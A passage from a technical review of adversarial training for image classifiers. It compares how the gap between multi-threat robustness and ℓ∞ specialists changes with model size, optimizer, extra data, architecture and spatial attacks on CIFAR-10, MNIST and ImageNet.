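From the smallest network to the largest, union accuracy with RAMP rises by about 10 points, but the ℓ∞ specialist's accuracy rises by 17.5, so the gap more than doubles. As a share of the specialist's accuracy, union accuracy falls from 90% to 81% with RAMP and from 88% to 79% with E-AT. Most of the E-AT drop comes between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. For the five larger networks, the share stays between 79% and 82%, so the gap grows roughly in proportion to the specialist's accuracy.

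The weaker WideResNet-28-10 is the exception, with a gap of only 6.4 points under RAMP. That figure needs checking, because Jiang and Singh report the same ℓ∞ accuracy (55.9%) and the same ℓ2 accuracy (74.7%) for both WideResNet-28-10 networks after RAMP, although the two specialists started 3.8 points apart. The match may be a coincidence or a copying error. They also write that RAMP's advantage grows with model size, but its lead over E-AT is 1.7 points on both ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70-16.

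Some of the differences between rows could be noise, because Croce and Hein tested the starting networks on only 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 points. But their own E-AT networks, tested on the same number of images, show the same pattern, with gaps of 7.5 points for ResNet-50, 10.4 for WideResNet-34-20 and 14.4 for WideResNet-70-16.

They also reported ℓ1 specialists for the smallest and largest designs. These reached 60.3% and 70.2% against ℓ1 attacks, so ℓ∞ remains the harder threat and sets the ceiling for both. After E-AT, the ResNet-18 was 11.6 points below its ℓ1 specialist and the WideResNet-70-16 was 11.9 points below. The loss against ℓ∞ attacks grew from 3.8 to 11.3 points, so the gap widens in the larger network mainly for ℓ∞.

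### How much of the gap is unfinished training?

Besides model size, extra images and brief fine-tuning affect the gaps in the table. The specialists were also trained by several research groups with different recipes. Brief fine-tuning may handicap the networks that had extra images more than the others. Croce and Hein filled half of each batch with these images, so in three epochs their networks saw at most 150,000 of the 500,000 available.

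Two of Croce and Hein's other experiments let us estimate the effect of brief training. In both, they took a WideResNet-70-16 trained against ℓ2 and fine-tuned it for three epochs. Fine-tuning against ℓ∞ alone gave 58.5% robust accuracy against ℓ∞, 7.1 points below the fully trained ℓ∞ specialist. Fine-tuning with E-AT gave a union accuracy of 49.7%, which is 15.9 points below the fully trained specialist but only 8.8 below the network fine-tuned against ℓ∞ alone.

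A similar comparison for ResNet-18 starts from an ℓ1 specialist. Three epochs of ℓ∞ training gave 44.2% accuracy, and three epochs of E-AT gave a union accuracy of 40.1%. That union accuracy is 8.0 points below the accuracy of the fully trained ℓ∞ specialist and 4.1 points below that of the briefly trained one.

Brief training thus accounts for almost half of the gap in both networks. The remaining gap is still about twice as large in the bigger network, but this comparison can't isolate size either, because the two networks started from models trained against different norms and only the larger one had extra training images. Three epochs of E-AT also include fewer ℓ∞ batches than three epochs of pure ℓ∞ training, so the multi-threat networks still trained less against the hardest threat.

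### Two sizes trained from scratch

Training from scratch removes the problem of brief fine-tuning. Croce and Hein trained a WideResNet-28-10, with about 36 million parameters, using the same multi-threat methods as for their ResNet-18 and no extra images. The ℓ∞ specialists reached 48.1% for ResNet-18 and 52.0% for the larger network. These are the union accuracies and gaps:

| Method | ResNet-18 union | ResNet-18 gap | WideResNet-28-10 union | WideResNet-28-10 gap |
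|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | 40.1 | 8.0 | 45.1 | 6.9 |
| SAT | 40.4 | 7.7 | 45.7 | 6.3 |
| E-AT | 42.4 | 5.7 | 46.4 | 5.6 |
| MSD | 43.9 | 4.2 | 46.9 | 5.1 |
| MAX | 44.0 | 4.1 | 47.4 | 4.6 |

Union accuracy rises by 3.0 to 5.3 points with every method, but the gap barely changes. It narrows slightly for the two weakest methods and widens slightly for the two strongest. With MAX, the best method for both networks, the gap grows by half a point, which is less than the uncertainty in the three-run averages.

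The choice of method matters less in the larger network, where the gaps differ by up to 2.3 points instead of 3.9. Extra capacity may make up for a crude way of combining the attacks and do little for a good one, but the WideResNet was also trained differently, for 30 epochs instead of 80 and with a different learning-rate schedule and loss. The comparison shows no sign that the gap widens as sharply as it did after fine-tuning, and little sign that tripling the size removes the conflict.

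### Five networks under one protocol

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, ran the most controlled comparison so far, although they were studying optimizers. They trained a ResNet-18, two WideResNets and two vision transformers on CIFAR-10. They trained each network for 100 epochs against ℓ∞, ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks alone, or against ℓ∞ and ℓ1 together, drawing one of the two attacks for each batch.

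The accuracies in the next table are for models trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual optimizer in adversarial training. The last two columns give the gaps for models trained with two other optimizers, AdamW and Muon. AdamW adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Muon changes each layer's update so that it has about the same strength in every direction.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | ℓ∞ specialist | Union | Gap, SGD | Gap, AdamW | Gap, Muon |
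|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 45.8 | 40.4 | 5.4 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 48.2 | 44.1 | 37.7 | 6.4 | 5.3 | 8.8 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 192.9 | 41.1 | 36.5 | 4.6 | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 85.7 | 31.0 | 29.6 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| ViT-L (transformer) | 303.1 | 34.3 | 32.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 3.6 |

These gaps use only the ℓ∞ specialists, because some of the reported ℓ1 specialists are unusable as a baseline. Yan and colleagues kept the checkpoint of each network that was most robust to ℓ∞ attacks, even when the network was trained against a different attack. For an ℓ1 specialist, that can be an early checkpoint, saved well before training finished. Their WideResNet-34-10 trained with SGD against ℓ1 has a reported accuracy of 33.3% against ℓ1 attacks, which would give a gap of −4.5 points.

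With SGD, the gap shows no consistent trend with model size. It goes from 5.4 to 6.4 to 4.6 points as the convolutional networks grow, and from 1.4 to 1.8 points between the two transformers. The smaller gap of WideResNet-34-20 is not much of an improvement, because both its specialist and multi-threat versions are less accurate than their ResNet-18 counterparts.

A larger network can represent more functions, so a drop in accuracy with size suggests a problem with the training. The WideResNet-34-20 in the fine-tuning table has the same design and was also trained without extra images, yet its ℓ∞ specialist reached 56.6%, about 15 points more than the one here. Yan and colleagues kept the training settings constant, which makes the comparison fair, but those settings seem to have suited the large networks badly. Their results therefore show how the gap changes with size under those settings,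 but not what it would be for a well-trained large network.

The effect of model size on the gap depends on the optimizer. As models get larger, the gap grows steadily from 3.1 to 7.9 points with AdamW, while with Muon it nearly doubles and then shrinks slightly. With SGD, the three sizes differ by only 1.8 points. Changing only the optimizer moves the gap by 2.3 points on ResNet-18, 3.5 on WideResNet-34-10 and 3.3 on WideResNet-34-20. Yan and colleagues report one result per setting, with no spread over repeated runs, so differences of about a point may be chance.

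Muon also raises union accuracy on WideResNet-34-20, from 36.5% with SGD to 39.2%. But it improves the ℓ∞ specialist by twice as much, so the gap widens by 2.8 points. A fourth optimizer, SAM, favors weights where small changes hardly affect the loss. On WideResNet-34-10, it raises union accuracy by 2.9 points over SGD and narrows the gap from 6.4 to 5.4 points.

The transformers' small gaps come with low accuracy. A network that gives every image the same label has a gap of zero, and ViT-B with AdamW is close to that, since its ℓ∞ specialist withstands attacks on only 12% of images. With SGD, training did not fail in this way, and ViT-B's union accuracy is 96% of its specialist's accuracy, compared with 88% for ResNet-18. The transformer's ℓ∞ specialist also withstands ℓ1 attacks on 32.6% of images without having trained on any. The figure is about 8% for all three convolutional networks,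 despite a seventeenfold difference in size. At least in these experiments, network design affects transfer between perturbation types much more than parameter count does.

### ImageNet: design at a fixed size

Results on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand classes, also allow comparisons between designs of similar size. ResNet-50 and the transformer XCiT-S each have about 26 million parameters, and the transformer DeiT-S has about 22 million. The usual budgets are 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 255 for ℓ1, and ℓ1 is the hardest threat. Croce and Hein made ℓ1 specialists and multi-threat networks by fine-tuning the same ℓ∞ specialists for one epoch, so both had equally brief training on ℓ1. The RAMP results are from Jiang and Singh.

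| Network | ℓ∞ specialist | ℓ1 specialist | Union, E-AT | Gap, E-AT | Union, RAMP | Gap, RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 29.8 | 27.4 | 21.7 | 5.7 | 20.9 | 6.5 |
| DeiT-S | 35.6 | 30.1 | 23.6 | 6.5 | – | – |
| XCiT-S | 41.7 | 33.9 | 26.7 | 7.2 | 29.1 | 4.8 |

Changing the design from ResNet-50 to XCiT-S raises union accuracy by 5.0 points with E-AT and 8.2 with RAMP, although the number of parameters barely changes. The gap widens with E-AT but narrows with RAMP. With E-AT, union accuracy is 78% or 79% of the ℓ1 specialist's accuracy for all three designs, so the better designs seem to improve specialists and multi-threat networks by about the same proportion.

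The narrower gap with RAMP is between Jiang and Singh's RAMP models and Croce and Hein's specialists. When Jiang and Singh ran E-AT themselves, they got 17.8% for ResNet-50 and 23.4% for XCiT-S, three to four points below Croce and Hein's figures. The RAMP gaps may therefore be too large. In Jiang and Singh's own comparison, RAMP beats E-AT by 3.1 points on ResNet-50 and 5.7 on XCiT-S, so the transformer does gain more from the better method.

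Yan and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet against ℓ∞ and ℓ1. Union accuracy on 2,000 test images was 20.2% with SGD, 16.2% with Muon and 2.5% with AdamW. The 17.7-point difference between SGD and AdamW is larger than the difference between any two designs in the table. They caution that Muon may need more tuning at this scale. They trained no specialists on ImageNet, so the gap can't be calculated from their results.

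Much smaller design changes can affect transfer too. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, changed only the stem, the first part of a network, which turns pixels into features. Many recent networks cut the image into separate patches there. Singh and colleagues replaced this step with a few small convolutions, which have overlapping fields of view and add very few parameters. They trained every network against ℓ∞ alone and tested it in all three norms, with a smaller ℓ1 budget of 75. These are the results after 50 epochs from random initial weights, in per cent:

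| Network | Stem | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | patches | 37.1 | 28.9 | 8.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | convolutions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 18.6 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | patches | 31.7 | 20.8 | 4.0 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | convolutions | 33.5 | 40.0 | 23.8 |
| ViT-S | patches | 31.8 | 35.5 | 15.1 |
| ViT-S | convolutions | 34.4 | 39.2 | 20.4 |

The ConvNeXt networks are modern convolutional designs. The isotropic version processes patches at a single resolution, as a transformer does. In the ordinary ConvNeXt-T, the new stem adds half a point of accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and almost ten points against ℓ1 attacks, so testing only against ℓ∞ would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

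The effect also depends on training. When Singh and colleagues started from a network already trained on untouched images, ConvNeXt-T reached 18.9% accuracy against ℓ1 attacks with the patch stem and 19.7% with the convolutional stem, so the convolutional stem's advantage almost disappeared. Adding heavy data augmentation, which distorts and mixes the training images, restored it. ℓ1 accuracy fell to 14.9% with the patch stem and rose to 24.6% with the convolutional stem.

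Better transfer gives multi-threat training a better starting point, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the final gap. A network trained only against ℓ∞ that starts with 20% ℓ1 accuracy might lose as much ℓ∞ accuracy to reach 50% as one that starts with 5%. Singh and colleagues did no adversarial training against ℓ1 or ℓ2, so their results show that a network's design affects how robustness transfers between norms, but not how much accuracy each network would lose under multi-threat training.

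## Do more data and longer training shrink the gap?

A larger network can represent more functions, and more images help training choose among them. Tramèr and Boneh found an early sign that images may be the scarcer resource. Their CIFAR-10 networks trained against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks reached 100% training accuracy, which in context means accuracy under the training attacks. The best of them withstood both attacks on 61.1% of new images, a drop of 38.9 points. Networks trained against a single attack dropped by at most 29.0 points (ℓ∞) and 33.8 points (ℓ1). The entire 5.1-point multi-threat gap therefore appeared on new images, with none on the training images.

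This fits Tramèr and Boneh's suspicion that the networks memorised images because they lacked features that resist both attacks. If photographs contain such features, more images should make them easier to find and shrink the gap. If they don't, more images will improve both specialists and multi-threat networks but never close the gap.

### Why robustness can take more images than accuracy

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues found the same kind of drop in networks trained against ℓ∞ alone. On CIFAR-10, robust error was much higher on test images than on training images, while on MNIST the two were close. They suggested that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly, and supported this with a proof about an artificial task.

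A small calculation, using illustrative numbers rather than theirs, shows why. Suppose each input has 3,072 values. In one class, each value averages +1 or −1 according to a fixed pattern, and in the other class the averages have the opposite signs. Random noise with a standard deviation of 3.7 makes any single value a weak clue to the class. A simple learner flips the signs of the training examples from the second class, averages all the examples to estimate the pattern, and uses the estimate as the weights of a linear classifier.

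With a single training example, this classifier is right on about 99.99% of new inputs, but only about 2% under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.5. Its weights include the noise in that example, which increases the sum of their absolute values and so makes the attack more effective. Averaging ten examples cancels much of the noise and raises accuracy under the same attack above 99.9%.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can avoid this need for extra data. On their task, one example is enough to train an accurate classifier, but training one that resists ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε takes at least on the order of ε²√d / log d examples, where d is the number of values in an input.

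This result alone does not predict a multi-threat gap. In the calculation above, the ten-example classifier's total averages about 3,072, and an ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 12 can shift it by only about 60. The ten examples that make the classifier robust to ℓ∞ attacks therefore make it robust to ℓ1 attacks too. A shortage of data would hurt the ℓ∞ specialist just as much as the multi-threat network. Scarce data could explain the gap only if resisting both attacks took more examples than resisting the harder one alone, which the theorem doesn't show.

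### A robust classifier that no one can learn

The need for data can be far greater. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, by Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert, constructs tasks for which a perfectly robust classifier exists but a given number of examples is far from enough to learn it.

For 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, their construction uses inputs with 23 values. The first 22 are each +1 or −1, and a random table with 2²², or about 4.2 million, entries assigns a label to every combination. The last value is tiny, and its sign reveals the label. An ordinary classifier can use that sign to classify every input correctly. Because a tiny perturbation can erase the last value, a robust classifier has to learn the table instead. But 50,000 examples reveal at most 1.2% of the table, and any learner can only guess the rest. Averaged over all such tables,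 the learner's robust accuracy is at most 50.6%.

No larger network or better training method would help on this task. Prach and Lampert also proved that enough data is always sufficient to learn a robust classifier if one with some margin exists, but the number of examples in their guarantee grows exponentially with the number of values in each input. For CIFAR-10 images and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, that number has about 3,700 digits.

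They also measured how robustness grows with data on real photographs, which differ from random tables. They trained networks with certified ℓ2 robustness at a budget of 36/255, or about 0.14, on subsets of CIFAR-10, making proportionally more passes over smaller subsets to keep the computation equal. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy by about 5 percentage points. More computation on the same images helped much less, and the benefit levelled off. Their networks could also fit the training images almost perfectly at a perturbation size of 1, about seven times the budget, so capacity was not the limiting factor for this amount of data.

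Another of their experiments suggests that robust networks cannot use faint patterns that help ordinary networks classify new images. They split the images into 3,072 components, ranked by how much the images vary along each, and removed components 17 to 512. An ordinary network still reached 86% accuracy on test images, mostly by using components too faint for a robust classifier. The robust network reached only 35%. The 16 strongest components were enough to fit the training images but not to generalise well.

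### Extra photographs and generated images

Researchers can add images from elsewhere to CIFAR-10's fixed training set. In 2019, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues took unlabelled photographs from the much larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from, labelled them with an ordinary classifier and used them in adversarial training. An ordinary classifier is good enough for the labelling because the photographs have not yet been adversarially perturbed.

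In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues replaced the extra photographs with images from generative models trained on the original dataset. They reached 66.10% robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks at the usual budget, 8.96 points above the previous best, and 78.31% against ℓ2 attacks, an improvement of 3.81 points. Even unrealistic images sampled from a Gaussian distribution helped somewhat. In 2023, Wang and colleagues used better generated images to reach 70.69% against ℓ∞ attacks.

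These gains make it harder for multi-threat networks to close the gap. The generated images improved ℓ∞ robustness more than ℓ2 robustness, and ℓ∞ robustness sets the upper limit on union accuracy at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets. A multi-threat network would have had to improve its union accuracy by about nine points just to keep the gap the same.

### A scaling law for one threat

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this could go. They trained WideResNets with between 6 and 316 million parameters against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, using between 5 and 100 million generated images. With rare exceptions, each network trained on each of its images only once. The images came from seven generators of varying quality, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics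 of generated and real images and is 0 when they are the same.

They then fitted several formulas to the results. One of them, slightly rearranged, is

L = A / N^α + B · (1 + FID)^ζ / D^β + E · (1 + FID)^γ

L is the test loss, which mixes ordinary and adversarial loss, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. The third does not shrink with either, so it sets the lowest loss that any amount of training on images of that quality can reach. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the main constants to 40 training runs with the best generator, and fitted the two quality exponents, ζ and γ, to runs with three other generators. The formula correctly predicted the loss for two generators left out of the fitting.

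According to the fit, the best way to use more computation is to increase network size and data at about the same rate, each roughly threefold for ten times the computation. By this standard, Wang and colleagues' network was too large and had trained on too few images. A network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, trained on more images with the same computation, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about a point higher than theirs. A larger run with 500 million samples reached 73.71%.

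The same fits predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images and unlimited computation. Getting close would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. The study's largest run used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extrapolates over many orders of magnitude. It also assumes the training methods and network designs of the time.

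Later in 2024, Prach and Lampert found that data had a similarly strong effect on certified ℓ2 robustness and the trend continued when they added generated images. Neither study included networks trained against several threats. Researchers could estimate the gap that would remain with unlimited data and network size by fitting the same kind of formula to multi-threat networks and comparing its last term with that of the specialists.

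### Images that people also get wrong

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether people can recognise nearly every attacked image, which would make the predicted ceiling of 90% surprising. Three members of their own team and GPT-4 labelled attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified, most of them only after an attack. The three people labelled about 64% correctly on average, 25 percentage points lower than on the same images before the attack. Assuming they would recognise every image that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

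Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked images, about 7% of the test set, to be invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, most of the people saw the same wrong object that the network predicted. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The study was small, with only three raters, all from the same team. The attacks targeted the network, so an attack designed to fool people might have lowered the raters' scores further. The agreement between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling could also be partly luck. Still, the result weakens the argument that human vision proves a robust classifier exists. It doesn't contradict the finding that CIFAR-10 photographs from different classes lie far apart, because an attack can produce a picture that looks like a deer but isn't close to any photograph of a deer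 in the dataset.

Invalid images could also account for part of the multi-threat gap. Some images may stay recognisable under every ℓ∞ attack but not under every ℓ1 attack. Such images would lower union accuracy but not the ℓ∞ specialist's accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues studied only ℓ∞, so their work does not show how common these images are.

### Extra data for multi-threat networks

The most direct published evidence comes from Jiang and Singh, who fine-tuned two ℓ∞ specialists that Gowal and colleagues trained in 2020, one with extra images and one without. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at the usual budgets and the accuracies Croce and Hein measured for the specialists. Accuracies are in percent, and differences are in percentage points.

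| | WideResNet-34-20, no extra images | WideResNet-28-10, extra images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ specialist | 56.6 | 62.9 | +6.3 |
| ℓ∞ after RAMP | 49.7 | 55.9 | +6.2 |
| Union after RAMP | 46.9 | 52.9 | +6.0 |
| Gap, RAMP | 9.7 | 10.0 | +0.3 |
| ℓ∞ after E-AT | 49.0 | 54.4 | +5.4 |
| Union after E-AT | 45.1 | 50.5 | +5.4 |
| Gap, E-AT | 11.5 | 12.4 | +0.9 |

With the extra images, union accuracy under RAMP is 6.0 points higher, even though the network has less than a fifth as many parameters. But the specialist is also 6.3 points better, so the gap is essentially the same. The pattern is the same under E-AT, which matters because the RAMP figures for this WideResNet-28-10 may contain a copying error. In both networks, most of the gap comes from lost ℓ∞ robustness. The remaining three or four points come from images that the network classifies correctly under ℓ∞ attacks but not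 under another type of attack.

The comparison changes network size along with the data, and Croce and Hein tested the specialists on only 1,000 images each, so a difference of a point or two in the gap could be due to chance. Their networks trained from scratch allow a comparison within one design, WideResNet-28-10. Without extra images, the ℓ∞ specialist reached 52.0% and the multi-threat network trained with MAX reached a union accuracy of 47.4%, a gap of 4.6 points. With extra images, the specialist reached 62.9% and the multi-threat network, now trained with RAMP, reached 52.9%. The specialist gained 10.9 points and the multi-threat network 5.5, so the gap more than doubled to 10.0 points.

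The two networks also differed in how long they trained against multiple threats, which probably explains much of the increase. The network without extra images trained against all three threats from the start. The one with extra images trained against ℓ∞ alone until the last three epochs, when RAMP added ℓ1 attacks, so it had little time to learn to resist ℓ1 attacks from the extra images.

A fairer test would be to train a multi-threat network from scratch on tens of millions of generated images and compare it with specialists trained the same way. Such a network is hard to find in the literature. Croce and Hein used extra data only with networks that had started as specialists, as did Jiang and Singh. Yan and colleagues trained their five CIFAR-10 networks on the original 50,000 images.

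### More samples for a vision transformer

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that more data also helps against several norms. In an additional experiment, more training samples lowered both ordinary error and robust error under a multi-norm attack. This doesn't show that the gap shrank, because specialists given the same samples would probably improve as well.

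Their theory explains when a network can fit its training data perfectly and still be robust on new inputs. It assumes a transformer with one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer. Each input consists of a few patches, one of which carries a fixed signal for its class while the others contain only random noise. The attacker may change each patch by up to τ in a single ℓp norm with p of at least 2. If the input dimension is high enough, the signal strong enough relative to the noise and number of samples, and τ small enough, training drives the robust training loss close to zero, and the robust test error is at most

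exp( −C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖)² )

Here d is the number of values in a patch, ‖μ‖ is the length of the signal, SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio and C is a constant. An attack half as long as the signal cuts the exponent to a quarter of what it would be with no attack.

The number of samples does not appear in this bound, but the bound applies only when the sample size times SNR² exceeds a threshold. A weaker signal therefore requires more samples.

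These assumptions leave out the conflict between ℓ∞ and ℓ1. The attacker uses one norm at a time, and the main theorem does not cover ℓ1. The data also lack the two competing kinds of evidence in Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task, because a single patch carries all the information about the label. The theory therefore shows that a network can memorise its training data and still be robust, but it does not show that memorising is harmless when the network has to resist several types of perturbation.

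### When longer training makes networks less robust

Longer training without new images can reduce robustness. In adversarially trained networks, robust accuracy on test images often peaks partway through training and then falls while ordinary accuracy keeps rising, a pattern called robust overfitting. When Yan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 against ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks with SGD, its union accuracy fell from 40.4% at the best checkpoint to 35.1% after the last of 100 epochs, while its accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 79.2% to 81.2%.

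Specialists overfit too, so the gap changes less than union accuracy does. These are the results for all five networks trained with SGD, with the gap measured from the ℓ∞ specialist at the corresponding checkpoint:

| Network | Union, best | Union, last | Gap, best | Gap, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 40.4 | 35.1 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 37.7 | 31.4 | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 36.5 | 33.3 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
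| ViT-B (transformer) | 29.6 | 24.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| ViT-L (transformer) | 32.5 | 26.6 | 1.8 | −1.0 |

Union accuracy falls by 3 to 6 points in every network, but the gap widens in only two. In ViT-L, the gap becomes negative because the ℓ∞ specialist loses more robustness than the multi-threat network. Training on a mixture of attacks may have made the multi-threat network's training images harder to memorise, but one run is not enough to tell.

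Overfitting can affect some threats more than others. The ResNet-18's accuracy against ℓ1 attacks fell from 52.2% to 48.0%, while an ℓ1 specialist stayed at about 53% to the end. In the worst case, a WideResNet-34-20 trained with Muon, ℓ1 accuracy fell from 47.7% to 11.1% while ℓ∞ accuracy fell by two points. The gap grew from 7.4 points to 35.7.

The choice of checkpoint can therefore badly distort the measured gap, so both networks need the same rule for choosing one. For the ResNet-18, the gap is 10.7 points when the best specialist checkpoint is compared with the last multi-threat checkpoint, but 1.4 points when the last specialist checkpoint is compared with the best multi-threat checkpoint.

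Some training methods reduce overfitting. A WideResNet-34-10 trained with SAM lost only 0.1 points of union accuracy between its best and last checkpoints, compared with 6.4 points with SGD. A large dataset alone doesn't prevent overfitting over 100 passes. On ImageNet, which has far more images than CIFAR-10, the union accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with SGD still fell from 20.2% to 7.8%.

### When long schedules pay

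Longer training is most useful when the network keeps seeing new images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 100 million generated images, which took as many steps as 2,000 passes through CIFAR-10 but involved almost no repetition. A network that sees each image once can gain little from memorising it. Prach and Lampert similarly found that extra computation on a fixed set of images soon stopped helping, and they expected it to help more with more data.

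The generated images also have to be good enough. Bartoldson and colleagues found that overfitting set in sooner on low-quality images, even when they were all different. They modelled this with another formula, in which the term that depends on data is

( B/D + (Q · FID)^(κ/β) )^β

As the number of images D grows, B/D approaches zero and the term levels off at (Q · FID)^κ, where Q and κ are fitted constants. More images of the same quality then hardly help. With perfect images, the FID is zero and the term keeps shrinking as D grows.

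Multi-threat networks may gain more from long training schedules than specialists do. E-AT splits its batches between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, so it needs roughly twice as many batches as an ℓ∞ specialist to train on as many ℓ∞ attacks. Those additional passes cause robust overfitting on 50,000 images, but they might not on a large supply of realistic generated images. This is a good reason to expect the gap to shrink with more data. However, specialists would also benefit from longer training, and networks fine-tuned with extra images have so far shown higher union accuracy without a smaller gap.

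## Does the answer depend on which perturbations are paired?

The ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks all change pixel values and differ only in how they measure the change. An attacker can also rotate, shift or bend the image, which moves the values to different pixels without altering them. Shifting a photograph by one pixel is hardly visible, but it changes the value of each pixel at a sharp edge by far more than an ℓ∞ budget allows. If the trade-off were specific to ℓp norms, it should disappear when one of the two attacks is spatial.

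### Hiding the strong feature

Tramèr and Boneh proved that the trade-off remains in a slightly modified version of the artificial task in Theorem 1. The features now form a grid, like pixels, and the strong feature x₀ follows a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation 1/α. The weak features all have the same distribution, so rearranging them does not help the attacker. A small rotation or translation helps only by moving x₀ to one of N positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 positions.

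Theorem 2 concerns an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η and a spatial attacker with N positions. The average of any classifier's error rates under the two attacks is at least

1/2 − O(1/√N)

The ℓ∞ attacker reverses the weak features, as in Theorem 1. The spatial attacker has to reverse the strong feature without changing any value, which takes two swaps. The first moves x₀ in among the weak features. A classifier can't distinguish it from them, because weak features have a standard deviation of 1 and values near 1 or −1 are common. The second swap moves a weak feature with a value close to the opposite class's strong feature into x₀'s original position. With 49 positions and α = 2, about a dozen of the weak features within reach lie within 0.5 of −1, so there is usually a suitable one.

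The resulting inputs look almost the same as those the ℓ∞ attacker makes from the other class. A small statistical difference remains, so the bound falls slightly short of 1/2. This difference roughly halves when the number of positions quadruples.

When α = 2, N = 49 and there are at least 200 weak features, one classifier is right at least 92% of the time under the ℓ∞ attack, and another is right at least 95% of the time under the spatial attack. Tramèr and Boneh estimated from 100,000 simulated inputs that no single classifier can have an average error much below 42.5% across the two attacks. Union accuracy is therefore at most about 57.5%, at least 34 points below what either of the first two classifiers achieves against its own attack.

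The proof of Theorem 2 needs a strong feature that a classifier can recognise only by its position. That is a lot to assume about photographs, because a rotation moves neighbouring pixels together, and a headlight three pixels to the left still looks like a headlight. Convolutional networks also detect the same patterns everywhere in an image. Theorem 2 is therefore weaker evidence about photographs than Theorem 1, even though its conclusion is almost as strong.

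### Rotations and translations on CIFAR-10

Tramèr and Boneh also measured this pair on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, shifts of up to 3 pixels and rotations of up to 30 degrees. The network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks withstood them on 71.0% of images, but withstood spatial attacks on only about 9%. The network trained only on spatial attacks withstood them on about 82.6% of images and ℓ∞ attacks on none. A network trained on the worse of the two attacks for each image reached a union accuracy of 65.7%, which is 5.3 points below the first network's 71.0% against ℓ∞ attacks.

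With the same network design and the same ℓ∞ budget, the gap when ℓ∞ was paired with ℓ1 was 5.1 points. In both cases the multi-threat network kept 92% of the attainable accuracy. Two very different conflicts in the data could have reduced accuracy by the same proportion by chance, but a shortage that affects any second threat, such as a shortage of images, would also produce this result. With 1,000 test images, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

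On MNIST the pairing mattered much more. The gap was 7.6 points for ℓ∞ with rotations and translations, but 19.4 points for the three ℓp norms together (71.8% for the weakest specialist, 52.4% for the union). Gradient masking probably explains much of the difference. It can't weaken the spatial attack used in training, which tries ten random transformations and keeps the worst instead of following gradients.

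Training also failed to find a better solution in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Rotating or shifting a picture leaves black pixels along its edges. Tramèr and Boneh pointed out that a system could detect these pixels and send pictures that have them to the spatial specialist and the rest to the ℓ∞ specialist. Its average accuracy over the two attacks would be about 76.8%, the best that these specialists allow. The network trained on both attacks with equal weight reached 73.0%, so nearly four points of the average trade-off were avoidable. Tramèr and Boneh took this gap as a possible hint of a limitation of adversarial training.

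The same trick doesn't settle the question for union accuracy, because the two specialists may fail on different images. The combined system could then withstand both attacks on as few as 53.6% of images. The trick also relies on a clue that the attack happens to leave at the edges of the image, which an attacker could remove by filling the edges with plausible background.

### Two changes in one image

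Union accuracy doesn't cover the blended attacks that Tramèr and Boneh call affine, in which the attacker spends a fraction β of the budget on one perturbation type and 1 − β on the other. With β = 1/3, for example, the attacker may shift the picture by 1 pixel, rotate it by 10 degrees and then add ℓ∞ noise at two thirds of the usual budget. They tested the networks trained on the worse of the two attacks:

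| Dataset | Pair | Union accuracy | Accuracy under affine attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and rotation-translation | 65.7 | 56.0 | 9.7 |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ and rotation-translation | 83.8 | 62.6 | 21.2 |

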